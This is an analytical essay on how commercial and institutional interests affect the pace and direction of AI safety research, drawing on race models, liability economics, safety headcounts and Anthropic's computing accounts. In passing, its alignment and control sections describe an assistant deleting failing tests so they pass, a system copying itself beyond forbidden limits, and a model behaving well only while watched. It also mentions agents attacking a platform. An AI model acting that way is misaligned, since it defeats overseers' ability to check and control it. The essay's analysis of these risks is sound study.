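# How commercial and institutional interests affect AI safety research, and whether they would matter if AI cannot be controlled

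## What counts as safety research, an interest, and an influence

AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or by misuse. The companies that build and sell the most capable systems do much of it, and government institutes, university departments and nonprofits funded by charitable grants do the rest. All of these bodies have aims besides safety. For example, a company needs customers, a ministry hopes its country will profit from the technology, and a professor has to win the next grant. Those aims may slow safety research, speed it up, or change which questions researchers study. Nobody has settled whether very advanced AI can be controlled, in any of the several senses of the word, and how much these effects matter depends partly on the answer.

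### Safety, capability and control

A team that tests whether a chatbot will coach a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, and then builds a filter to block the answers, is doing safety research. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as by training a model to write longer programs without help. The two are defined by their purposes, but a single piece of work can serve both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product.

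Counting safety work therefore requires a rule for the mixed cases, and the choice of rule changes the total. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research computing power goes to safety. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had counted computing power that advanced safety and capability equally as capability. A rival that counted it as safety would report a higher safety share for the same experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log their computing jobs and disclose how much goes to capability research. One supplement covers where capability research ends, and another covers attacks and loopholes, because a company under an agreed slowdown would have a reason to relabel its work.

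Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make some failing tests pass, an aligned assistant fixes the program rather than deleting the tests. The control problem is how to keep an AI system that is more capable than people within limits that people set. Suppose a company has a system that runs its computer network better than any engineer could, and forbids it to copy itself onto outside machines. That rule is hard to enforce because the system understands the network better than the people guarding it. Perfect alignment might solve the control problem, since the system would respect the limits people intended. Monitoring and off-switches are attempts at control that do not rely on the system's good intentions. An assistant that deletes tests is misaligned, but it poses no control problem as long as the programmer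 can notice and restore them.

A commercial interest is a stake in revenue, market share, share price or avoided liability. A company that sells a chatbot to banks has a commercial interest in keeping it polite, because the banks will cancel if it insults their customers. An institutional arrangement is any rule, form of ownership, source of funding or career path that determines who may do which research. For example, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists at technology companies generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. A commercial interest probably helps to explain that arrangement, but other arrangements have no commercial motive. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview with a university student whose mentors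 opposed work with human subjects. A mentor's veto can determine what a student studies as firmly as a company lawyer's can.

### Pace and direction

Interests can affect the pace of safety research (how much useful safety knowledge people gain per year) or its direction (how they divide their effort among questions). An interest can improve one while making the other worse.

A hypothetical company has a safety budget of $50 million: $10 million for stopping offensive chatbot replies, $20 million for preventing misuse by criminals, and $20 million for supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The next year it doubles the budget to $100 million and spends all of it on offensive replies. If knowledge grows roughly in proportion to spending, the company now learns more about safety each year, so the pace of its research has risen, but its direction has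 narrowed to one question. The change is a tenfold increase to a customer who worries about rude chatbots and a $20 million cut to someone who worries about agents.

Doubling the budget for a single question may produce much less than double the knowledge, because the tenth team on a problem usually finds less than the first did. The pace of safety research can also be measured relative to how fast AI systems change. If safety knowledge doubles while the systems change four times over, the people responsible for them understand them less well than before, even though research has not slowed down.

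### Who does the research now

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, do not readily disclose how many people they employ on safety. They declined to tell the columnist Parmy Olson, who turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for a count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mint reprinted the column as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* and included Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, roughly 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

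Glass.ai built the figure from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and it probably errs in both directions. It misses people whose public profiles do not mention safety. But it also includes "safety fellows" on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are typically outsiders a company pays for reporting flaws, although it is supposed to count full-time workers. Not all 373 people counted are researchers, because Glass.ai looked for anyone doing safety-related work, including security. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic objected to the estimate of 119 for its own staff, saying that safety work runs through all its key teams. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

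Even an exact headcount would be only a rough guide to what a team will find. Olson mentions that a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work at Google DeepMind that earned its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses this example to show how much publicity a small effort can attract, but it also shows that a small team can produce important results.

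Another measure of safety research is its share of computing power, for which Anthropic has published figures. In a sample week in July 2026, Soni reported, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because of how it classified mixed work. Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), adds the company's caveats that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power and that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. The figures also cover only one week and come from the company with the most to gain from them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to place independent evaluators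 inside the company to monitor such figures. The 6 per cent and Glass.ai's 3 per cent do not show that safety gets a larger share of computing power than of staff, because Glass.ai's total includes all employees, even those in sales and administration, while Anthropic's covers only research computing.

Britain has made the largest recent government funding announcement for which clear figures are available. The Straits Times, in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, reported in October 2026 that the country's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before companies release them, would receive an additional £120 million. The article doesn't give the institute's existing budget or staff numbers, so we can't calculate its total annual funding from the article.

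techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), puts the whole British package for AI security at more than £415 million. Most of that is not safety research. It includes £60 million for a national "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that tracks software vulnerabilities, and both defend the country's computers rather than examine what AI systems do. A further £165 million goes to a biosecurity initiative, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution in kind could thus exceed the government's in cash. techUK, a trade association for the technology industry, had itself lobbied for more money for the AI Security Institute, which is a small reminder that commercial interests sometimes favour public safety research.

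No reliable total exists for the people or money involved in AI safety research at universities or among charities' grantees. A philosopher who writes about AI and a computer scientist who spends one day a week on it are hard to count, and many academics who work on safety questions never call their work AI safety. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which centres on matters such as fairness and accountability. Of these, 77 placed themselves in more than one research area, and about seven in ten worked in academia. The academic share is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through a single conference.

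### When an interest has influenced research

An interest has influenced a piece of research only if the work would have been different without it. The interest may have changed the question, the method, the date, the size of the effort or the version made public. Influence in this sense does not imply wrongdoing. If a bank refuses to buy a chatbot until it stops inventing account balances, the seller has a commercial reason to study why chatbots invent things, and the resulting research may be excellent.

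"Without it" is most useful if it means the same company, with the same people and models, except that the decision at issue no longer affects revenue, share price or liability. If we removed all commerce from Anthropic, there would be no Claude to study, so it would be true but unhelpful to say that nearly every safety paper the company has written is the product of a commercial interest.

Money can also influence a whole field without changing any scientist's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company picks out scientists whose views already suit it, funds them and leaves them alone. Suppose that ten researchers study the harm chatbots do, and that five blame users' habits and five blame the product's design. A company funds the five who blame users. They reach the same conclusions they would have reached anyway, but they publish more papers, and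 ten years later most papers in the field blame users' habits. Anyone who claims that money influenced research therefore has to specify whether they mean a study or a field.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues take their evidence mostly from older industries and from social media, and some of it doesn't show that research differed because of an interest. Studies funded by drug and device manufacturers routinely report higher effectiveness than other studies. Bias could produce that pattern, but so could manufacturers' sensible habit of paying for trials of drugs they already have grounds to think will work. Testimony and documents that record the reason for a decision are better evidence. Four Meta employees gave internal papers to the US Congress and alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, in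 order to avoid regulatory concerns. If that allegation is correct, the research differed because of the interest. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have protected the privacy of minors, which is the kind of alternative explanation that any claim of influence has to rule out.

In AI safety, a common rival explanation is tractability: researchers choose problems on which existing methods readily produce results. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees described a colleague in large-scale human-subjects research who wanted to return to computational benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result. Cost matters too. One researcher planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but lost a major grant and could not run it. Another interviewee put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper.

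Researchers' convictions also compete with commercial and institutional interests as an explanation for what gets studied. People skip questions they think unimportant and methods they distrust, and in the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than researchers who study AI in its social setting did. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to such studies, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Effects on their careers scored only 0.93. A shortage of human studies that an observer might blame on companies therefore also appears in a largely academic sample. However, respondents were judging their own motives, and career pressure may be hard to notice in oneself. Time and funding also depend partly on institutions, so the survey weakens the commercial explanation more than the institutional one.

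Lack of access to models is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the influence of an interest. An outsider who cannot inspect a model's inner workings cannot study them, whatever her beliefs or funding. But companies decide who gets access. A company may refuse it to protect a dangerous model from theft or to avoid bad publicity from an embarrassing finding, and outsiders cannot tell which. Lack of access can therefore rule out an interest as the explanation only if the company withheld access for a reason unrelated to that interest.

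Sometimes an interest and a rival explanation would each have been enough to produce the same outcome. For example, a company may have a commercial reason to drop a project that its researchers have independently concluded is hopeless. By the test, the interest made no difference, because the project would have ended anyway. That is the right answer for anyone deciding whether to change the company's incentives, but only until somebody finds a promising new method.

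In an invented case where the test is easy to apply, a company's researchers find that its assistant often helps callers talk their way past a bank's identity checks. The team wants to publish, and security reviewers find nothing in the paper that would help a criminal. The finance office holds the paper back for seven months, until the company has sold new shares, and the reason recorded in a memo is the share price. Tractability cannot explain the delay, because the work was complete, and neither can the team's convictions or its access to the model. Without the share sale, the paper would have appeared seven months sooner. The company's financial interest delayed everyone else in learning of the flaw but did not affect the study's question or method.

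Suppose, in another invented example, that two months before a product launch a company closes a six-person group working on the mathematics of the control problem and moves all six to monitoring the product for paying customers. The timing suggests that the launch caused the closure, but the closure might well have happened anyway. The group had proved nothing new for a year, its leader had begun to doubt the approach, and a university team with no product to sell gave up the same line of work that spring. The launch is more likely to have influenced the reassignment, since without it some of the six might have moved to other long-range problems. The cause of the closure remains undecided without evidence that could settle it, such as minutes of the meeting that closed the group or a record of what the company did with stalled groups in years when it launched nothing.

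## Why companies pay for some safety work and not for other kinds

A company has three commercial reasons to pay for safety research. The work can protect its reputation, satisfy regulators and courts, or make its product more useful. Each reason favours different research, and for some dangers none of the three applies.

### What each reason rewards

Companies have a reputational reason to fund research on failures that customers and journalists can see. A company that wants its chatbot to stay polite will pay people to try to provoke insults from it before release, then train it not to produce them. The company has less reason to study whether a future model might behave well only while testers are watching, because no customer has complained about that yet.

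Regulation rewards work that a company can show to an official or a judge. Where a law requires tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, companies will pay for the tests and for good records of them. They have no such reason to study a danger that no rule mentions. Studying it can expose them to lawsuits, because a written finding proves that the company knew about the danger. Meta's lawyers allegedly advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children, which would fit this pattern.

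Making a product more useful is probably the steadiest incentive, because usefulness affects revenue every month and not only after an accident. A model that follows instructions more closely is a better product, so companies have a good commercial reason to fund alignment research on the systems they already sell.

Companies have a much weaker reason to study how to control systems far more capable than today's. A company that expects to build such a system has some reason to learn how to control it, since few customers would knowingly buy an agent that its maker cannot stop. But any sale is years away and may never happen. Companies have nevertheless promised resources for this research. Gan (2026) recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent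 systems over four years. Leaders may make such a pledge because they fear a catastrophe or because they want to recruit researchers who do, and we can't tell which from the pledge alone.

### Why the spending stops too early

The economic argument that companies will do too little safety research starts with the fact that a company bears the full cost of the research it does. It pays the salaries and gives up whatever else its staff and chips could have done. In share-offering documents quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. An hour of chip time used for a safety experiment is therefore unavailable for serving paying customers or developing the next model.

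A company that pays for safety work receives only part of the benefit, because some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on others. Such harm is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision, such as factory smoke that drifts over a neighbouring town. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that because frontier AI systems can harm people other than their developers, market incentives will probably push developers to underinvest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares these harms to pollution and tobacco, and adds that companies may systematically neglect risks whose consequences arrive long after the decision.

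Finally, a company cannot lose more than its own value in a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for anyone who lacks the assets to compensate victims in full. Once a company is bankrupt, further damage costs its shareholders nothing. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes the same point about AI developers, who cannot pay more than they have even if they legally owe more.

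In an invented example, a company worth $150 billion is about to build a system with a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, including the loss of the company. Each $1 billion of safety research halves the chance.

| Total spent on safety | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected loss the last $1 billion saves the company | Expected loss the last $1 billion saves society |
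|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | $3 billion | $200 billion |
| $2 billion | 1% | $1.5 billion | $100 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.5% | $0.75 billion | $50 billion |
| $8 billion | 0.016% | $0.02 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $9 billion | 0.008% | $0.01 billion | $0.8 billion |

The company stops spending on safety at $2 billion, because a third billion would reduce its expected losses by only $750 million. Society would want it to spend $8 billion. The company therefore leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is 64 times the chance society would accept. Holding it liable for the whole $10 trillion wouldn't change how much it spends, because a court could not collect more than $150 billion.

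*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that higher liability probably does little to increase spending on extreme risks. The example partly supports this. If the company somehow had to count all $10 trillion, the loss it was trying to avoid would grow 67-fold, but its spending would grow only fourfold. However, the extra $6 billion would remove nearly all of the remaining risk.

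That result depends on safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. If $1 billion of research removed only a hundredth of the risk instead of half, the company would save only $60 million by spending the first billion, so it would spend nothing. Society would still gain $4 billion from the same research. Companies are therefore most likely to abandon problems where progress is slow, even when the public would want somebody to keep working on them.

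Limited assets can also make safety cheaper for the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Beard's point that money a company spends on care is money that victims might otherwise have taken from it in court. In the example, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, a dollar of safety research costs the owners about 96 cents, because in 4 cases out of 100 they would have lost the dollar anyway. This discount is too small to close the gap in the table, though it would matter more for a company that expected to go bankrupt.

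The best evidence for the argument comes from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence from environmental liability that companies behave differently when they cannot pay for the damage they might do, and that compulsory insurance can help. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market. The argument also counts only a company's financial losses. An executive who thinks her product might kill everyone could lose her own life and her children's lives, and bankruptcy law does not limit that loss. She may therefore spend more on safety than the table predicts, although her family's lives are a tiny part of what the public would lose.

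### What a race adds

A company that takes time over safety may lose the market to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

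A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity, e, determines how it values a rival's success. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For example, two teams might each have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, with neither knowing its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level, s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. At a safety level of 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so the team benefits from the cut. The other team makes the same calculation, and both keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the gain equals the loss.

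The race therefore ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to full safety. Neither team would benefit from raising its safety alone, because it would lose more by winning less often than it would gain by winning more safely.

For n teams the same steps give a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive further formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

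| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams, more enmity between them and more information all raise the danger here. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

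In this model, safety means precautions that slow development. The trade-off would not apply to a discovery that made a system safer without slowing anyone down. The model therefore explains why a company might skip three months of tests better than why it might have a small research budget.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would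 harm a firm just as much if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

The critical size also determines whether more money lowers the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but in a crowded market it raises the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule removes the pressure on each of them to cut corners.

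Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models their contest as a race in which the losses from failure can far exceed the sum invested.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that observe and respond to each other. Each can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

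Whether firms race or slow down depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that have got ahead of safety. In one example, safety advances at half the top speed of development. If the effective hazard is below 0.5 in the model's units, the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Above 1, they can sustain restraint but not a permanent race. Between 0.5 and 1, either can last, even though both firms would earn more by holding back together. At 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 per cent of its payoff, so it doesn't slow down. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader may race on regardless.

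Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model, because a firm gives up less growth when it waits for safety to catch up. If safety advanced at three quarters of top speed and the hazard was constant, the two thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. However, safety knowledge arrives at a fixed rate in the model whatever the firms do, so the model can't be used to work out who would pay for the faster research.

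Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information from *Racing to the Precipice*. When firms can hide their newest AI models, one that stops holding back can build up a lead before its rival notices, so restraint is harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once, so a team that knows about its rival learns only how much risk it must take to win. Real companies can respond to what they see, so Fudenberg and Koh's later model is the better guide to whether openness would help them slow down together.

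*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of companies' desire to win from that of the externality, the risk each company imposes on others. In its model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The desire to win accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between these two cases, or 44 per cent in a less dangerous scenario, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the two forces.

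Those figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 18 months, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies put half of their computing power into capability research, which means he attributed to the contest whatever the other forces did not explain. On the same assumptions, a coordinated slowdown would reduce the risk much more than a larger safety budget. The slowdown would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent, whereas a rule that made every company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety would lower it to about 54 per cent.

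### When safety sells

Gan leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs, but customers are the main reason to expect more safety than race models predict. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer their clients. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses its reputation or has to pay a fine. Both the agencies and the supplier can pay for further safety training.

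In this model, competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take clients from rivals, and the agency ignores the rivals' losses. The supplier may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only what it can negotiate in fees. For example, with invented numbers, if $1 million of training saved ten agencies $300,000 each, it would be worth $3 million, but a supplier that recovered 30 per cent of the savings would get back only $900,000 and lose $100,000.

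Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. He excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that additional safety training doesn't make the model less useful. His result therefore supports the claim that safety helps sell a product when it prevents ordinary accidents, which happen often enough for customers to notice and punish. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise acknowledges that fear of losing users' trust may give developers more reason to invest in safety over the long run than short-term competition suggests.

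The comparison with cybersecurity, which optimists also make, suggests that companies will pay well to protect their customers but much less to protect everyone else. Cybersecurity became a large industry as break-ins grew more expensive, and a bank that buys security software is protecting itself. By contrast, if an AI agent helped cause a catastrophe, its buyer would bear only a small part of the damage, and most of the victims would not be customers.

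Incidents can change what a company does. xAI added technical limits to image generation in its chatbot Grok after users made sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. But such limits are not research, and they fix only the failure that people complained about.

### Whether outside money adds anything

A charity may achieve little by funding safety work that companies already pay for because it benefits them. Some people in the AI safety field made this argument in 2026. They reasoned that a company spends on safety until the last dollar earns it as much as a dollar spent on capability would. Suppose a company plans to spend $20 million on stopping its agents from deleting customers' files, and a charity gives a university $5 million to do a quarter of that work. The company can now get the same result for $15 million.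 The other $5 million goes to its next most profitable use, which is probably capability research. When outside funding pays for work that a company would have done anyway, this is called substitution.

The arithmetic assumes that the company would have done the same work just as soon. If the university finishes a year earlier, everyone can use the result a year sooner, which matters when capability is growing quickly. The arithmetic also assumes that outside research replaces the company's own. But a public test that reveals when an agent has hidden a mistake might make the company's spending on repairs more productive, which might lead the company to spend more.

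The company also might not spend the money it saved on capability research. If its safety budget were fixed, it would move the money to another safety question, so the charity would have changed the direction of the company's research without speeding up AI. Charity funding is also less likely to replace company spending on findings that help every company, because each has a reason to wait for a rival to pay for them. The argument is therefore strongest for work whose benefits a single company can keep, such as making its own product more reliable. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare what companies spent on a topic before and after charities began to fund it, using similar topics that charities did not fund as a control.

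Some people make a related argument that safety work can be wasted, or even do harm, by preventing small incidents. After a visible failure, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, executives and governments become alarmed and put more effort into safety. This prevents further incidents, so the alarm fades and they reduce their effort again. A charity that prevents small incidents may therefore only replace work that companies and governments would have done in response to them. People who accept this argument prefer to fund political campaigns, ways of verifying a treaty, or research on controlling much more capable systems.

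This works only if small incidents come before large ones and resemble them. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give no useful warning. The response also has to address the right danger. xAI's limits on pictures, for example, did nothing for the control problem. Allowing a preventable incident to happen also means that people are certain to be harmed for a benefit that may not follow. Some safety research can provide a warning before anyone is harmed. If a team shows in a sealed test that a model will attack other computers, governments have a reason to act before the model attacks anyone.

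Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the argument some support, because in it a higher hazard makes restraint easier to sustain. Research that only made racing less dangerous could therefore weaken the firms' reason to hold back, while research that helped safety knowledge keep up with capability would strengthen it. The firms in the model know the hazard, but real executives have to guess it, and an incident can quickly change their guess. In the example where safety advances at half of top speed, an incident that convinced both firms the hazard was 0.9 rather than 0.4 would make lasting restraint possible, but they might still keep racing.

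## How commercial decisions speed up or slow down safety research

Safety researchers need computing power, colleagues and enough time to finish their work before a model goes on sale. Company leaders decide how much of this to give them, but must also satisfy customers and the teams building the next model.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the problem. It dissolved the team in May 2024. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

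Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, also said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, so it could count other alignment work towards the total. Even so, a broken promise is better evidence of influence than a small budget, because the company had already said how much it thought the work deserved. The reports don't establish whether the computing power went to ChatGPT's customers or to training new models.

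The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI based it on the chips it had in 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power that year and doubles its supply annually, reaching 800 by 2026. A safety team that receives 20 units every year has 20 per cent of the total in 2023 but only 2.5 per cent in 2026. A target set as a share of current spending would grow with the budget. Gan cites one such proposal, a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

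### What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares, which gave outsiders a fuller view of its computing costs. Gan concludes from the filing that at least 73 per cent of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. The figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) support this.

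| Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the total in 2026, but not all of the other 73 per cent was research. Free access to Claude could account for 7 percentage points, and the 66 per cent estimated for training and research includes employees' own use of Claude.

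These figures do not list safety research separately. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), which describes an earlier draft of the filing, reports that Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research and called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Gan quotes the public version, in which the company explains that it assesses computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The only guide is therefore the sample week in July 2026, when safety received about 6 per cent of research computing. If that week was typical, and the bottom row of the table is a fair measure of research, safety used roughly $360 million of computing power in six months. Anthropic may have spent nearly twice as much on free access.

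The accounts suggest that safety research gets a small share of computing power more because of work on the next model than because of paying customers. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar of computing power it used to serve paying customers, and it had more demand than it could meet. It still kept most of its computing power for other uses. Gan infers that the company values an extra unit of computing power for research more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers.

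That choice may itself be commercial. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive, because releases drive usage and revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the public filing similarly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), describing the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. But a company whose founders believed that only a leading developer could make AI safe might make the same choice without caring about revenue, so these accounts alone don't establish that the motive is commercial.

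Anthropic has enough cash for its safety research. Mowshowitz puts the company's funds at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. But Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a safety team that needs many more chips this month will usually have to take them from elsewhere in the company.

Anthropic's contracts for future computing capacity may also make delay more expensive. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the contracts require a minimum payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, so it would still owe that money if a safety problem delayed a launch by three months. This pressure could ease before the end of the decade because Anthropic can leave some deals early. It can end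 a large one with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the deal's initial periods end in early 2027.

### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, the economist Gan asks who should give up computing power if a regulator wants a company to do more safety research. He used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The paper's probabilities come from a scenario with assumed risks, so they do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

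The scenario starts from the same AI Futures Project example as Gan's model of racing companies. In it, one company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The company gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. If it keeps to that split, it has a 75 per cent chance of losing control of its AI.

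In the model, every month that the company has a dangerous system carries some risk, and so does every increase in capability, however gradual. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion. Half of the initial rate of learning comes from watching the systems the company already runs, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half rises with the square root of safety research's share of computing power. Almost tripling that share, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent.

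If the company takes the chips from serving customers, each new capability still arrives on its original date, and the company knows more about safety by then. However, customers get worse service during the 18 months.

If capability researchers give up the chips, the company gains the same safety knowledge and has longer to learn before each new capability arrives. However, it also spends more months exposed to danger at each capability level. Customers wait longer for better AI and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. In the model, halving capability research's share delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because research speed falls by a smaller proportion than computing power and the company's total computing power doubles every six months.

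Gan compares rules that cost customers the same amount, 11.5 per cent of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. These are some of his results:

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up more at the start | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
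| Capability research gives up a constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Giving safety a larger but constant share lowers the chance from 75 to 58 per cent, and spending more of that share early lowers it further, to 51 per cent. Early spending helps because knowledge gained in the first month protects the company for the remaining 17 months. Customers also lose less when computing power is diverted early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. A company that waits until its systems are visibly dangerous before funding safety research would lose most of the benefit of spending early.

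The last row assumes that customers could never use more than 45 per cent of the chips. They then lose little if capability research slows down, since finishing it sooner would not free any chips they could use. If they could use all the freed chips at once, they would lose a lot from the delay, and it would be better to take the computing power from customers instead. With this budget and the original split, that becomes the better choice when customers would use more than 63.5 per cent of the chips after capability research ends.

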